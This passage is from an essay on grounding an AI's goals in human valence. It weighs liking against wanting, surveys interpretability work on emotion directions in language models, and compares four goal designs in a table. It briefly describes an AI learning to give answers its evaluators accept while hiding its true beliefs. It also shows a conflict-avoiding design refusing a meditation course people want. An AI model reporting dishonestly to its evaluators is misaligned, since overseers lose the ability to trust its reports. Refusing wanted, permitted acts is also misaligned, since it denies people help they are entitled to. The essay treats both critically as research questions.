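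Watching what people do is not enough either, because the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). Someone who keeps buying lottery tickets might enjoy the suspense, or might dislike it but overestimate the chance of winning.

Developers could ask the AI how much pleasure an action would cause. However, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an AI that reports its beliefs honestly, even if all the feedback is correct. The AI might instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would accept, which could match the truth throughout training and differ from it later. For example, the evaluators might be right about who enjoys dinner but wrong about whether someone with an unusual brain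 implant feels pleasure. The theorem does not show that such training usually fails, and it does not cover methods that examine the AI's internal workings.

Some researchers have studied how language models represent emotion by examining their internal activity, which at any moment is a long list of numbers. A "direction" corresponds to a weighted sum of these numbers. According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction captured positive and negative sentiment across tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues later extracted directions for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, and found that these directions differed mainly in valence and arousal.

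These results do not show that the models represent valence as one variable. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a valence axis that matched ratings of emotion words with a correlation of 0.97. But the researchers built the axis by combining several components of the model's activity to fit ratings the model itself had given. As with the brain decoder trained on chilli and chocolate, the combination could match the ratings even if the model had no single valence scale. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found evidence of nonlinear structure, which a single direction cannot fully describe.

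Researchers could test whether a model's concept of valence combines liking and wanting by using descriptions in which the two differ, such as a smoker craving a cigarette that will give no pleasure, or someone enjoying a song they would never have chosen. Emotion words like "joy" are a poor test because they often suggest both.

### Four designs

Developers could make the AI's goal one fixed component, or whatever performs the function of valence. They could also have the AI keep several readings and avoid acts on which those readings conflict, or have it defer to people's considered judgement. The table applies each design to three acts. The second row assumes that the AI infers valence from what people choose, and the third uses the two readings above.

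| Design | Good dinner (liking +6, wanting +6) | Drug that causes craving (liking 0, wanting +10) | Cure for a craving (liking 0, wanting −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix liking | For | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Keep the functional role | For | For | Against |
| Avoid conflicts | For | Refuses: scores are 0 and 5 | Refuses: scores are 0 and −5 |
| Defer to people | For, if they agree | Asks | Asks |

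Making liking the AI's goal protects people from being filled with cravings. But developers would need a measure of liking that worked for every pleasure. Facial reactions to tastes can't measure how much people enjoy play or good news, and ratings can change for reasons other than liking, as when Weber's participants rated items lower after losing them. An AI with this goal would also approve of a drug that made people enjoy everything and pursue nothing. And if a later model divided liking into separate properties for food and play, the AI would face the same crisis.

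A functional definition would survive changes in what scientists believe about mechanisms. De Blanc's method comes close to this, since it matches states by what they do. But researchers would have to establish that a single state guides both learning and choice, and that this state is the one people value. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for saline. The users said both were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more. An AI that inferred valence from their choices would conclude they enjoyed the dose. It would make a similar mistake if it looked for Byrnes's control signal, which concerns motivation rather than pleasure.

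Developers can keep several readings even if scientists don't know which one is right, but at least one of them has to be good. Both readings in the table miss the benefit of curing a craving, because neither counts how much someone may want to be free of it. The rule can also be too cautious. If a meditation course increased liking by 4 and reduced wanting by 6, it would score 4 on one reading and −1 on the other, and the AI would refuse to offer it to people who would gladly take it. Developers could allow small conflicts between readings, but they would then have to decide how much gain on one justifies a given loss on another, which is the weighting problem again.

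If the AI defers to people's considered judgement, its designers don't have to write the answer into it in advance. Scientists would still have to measure liking, wanting and how people felt separately, because people would need to know how an act would affect each of them. Ratings of ordinary evenings would not be enough. *Implications of automated ontology identification* asks where information about human values would come from if an AI learned to translate concepts using a narrow set of answers to objective questions. If nobody had been asked about a drug that increased only wanting, the data would not include people's verdict on it.

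This design can fail if the AI's model of people changes too. *Ontology identification* gives the example of an AI whose instructions describe its programmers as made of carbon atoms, but which then finds only quantum fields. People's judgement may also be a poor guide to what is good. Arbital's essay considers letting someone review the results of different ways of working out human values and reject any that horrified them. But it notes that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by how little later people valued a glorious death in battle.

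The third and fourth designs work better together. The AI could act without asking when its readings agreed, and ask rather than refuse when they conflicted. People could then accept the meditation course and reject the drug that causes craving. The AI would also need to ask about acts that none of its readings supported but that people might want, such as the cure. It would have to ask before giving anyone the drug, because people who had already taken it might say yes because they wanted more.
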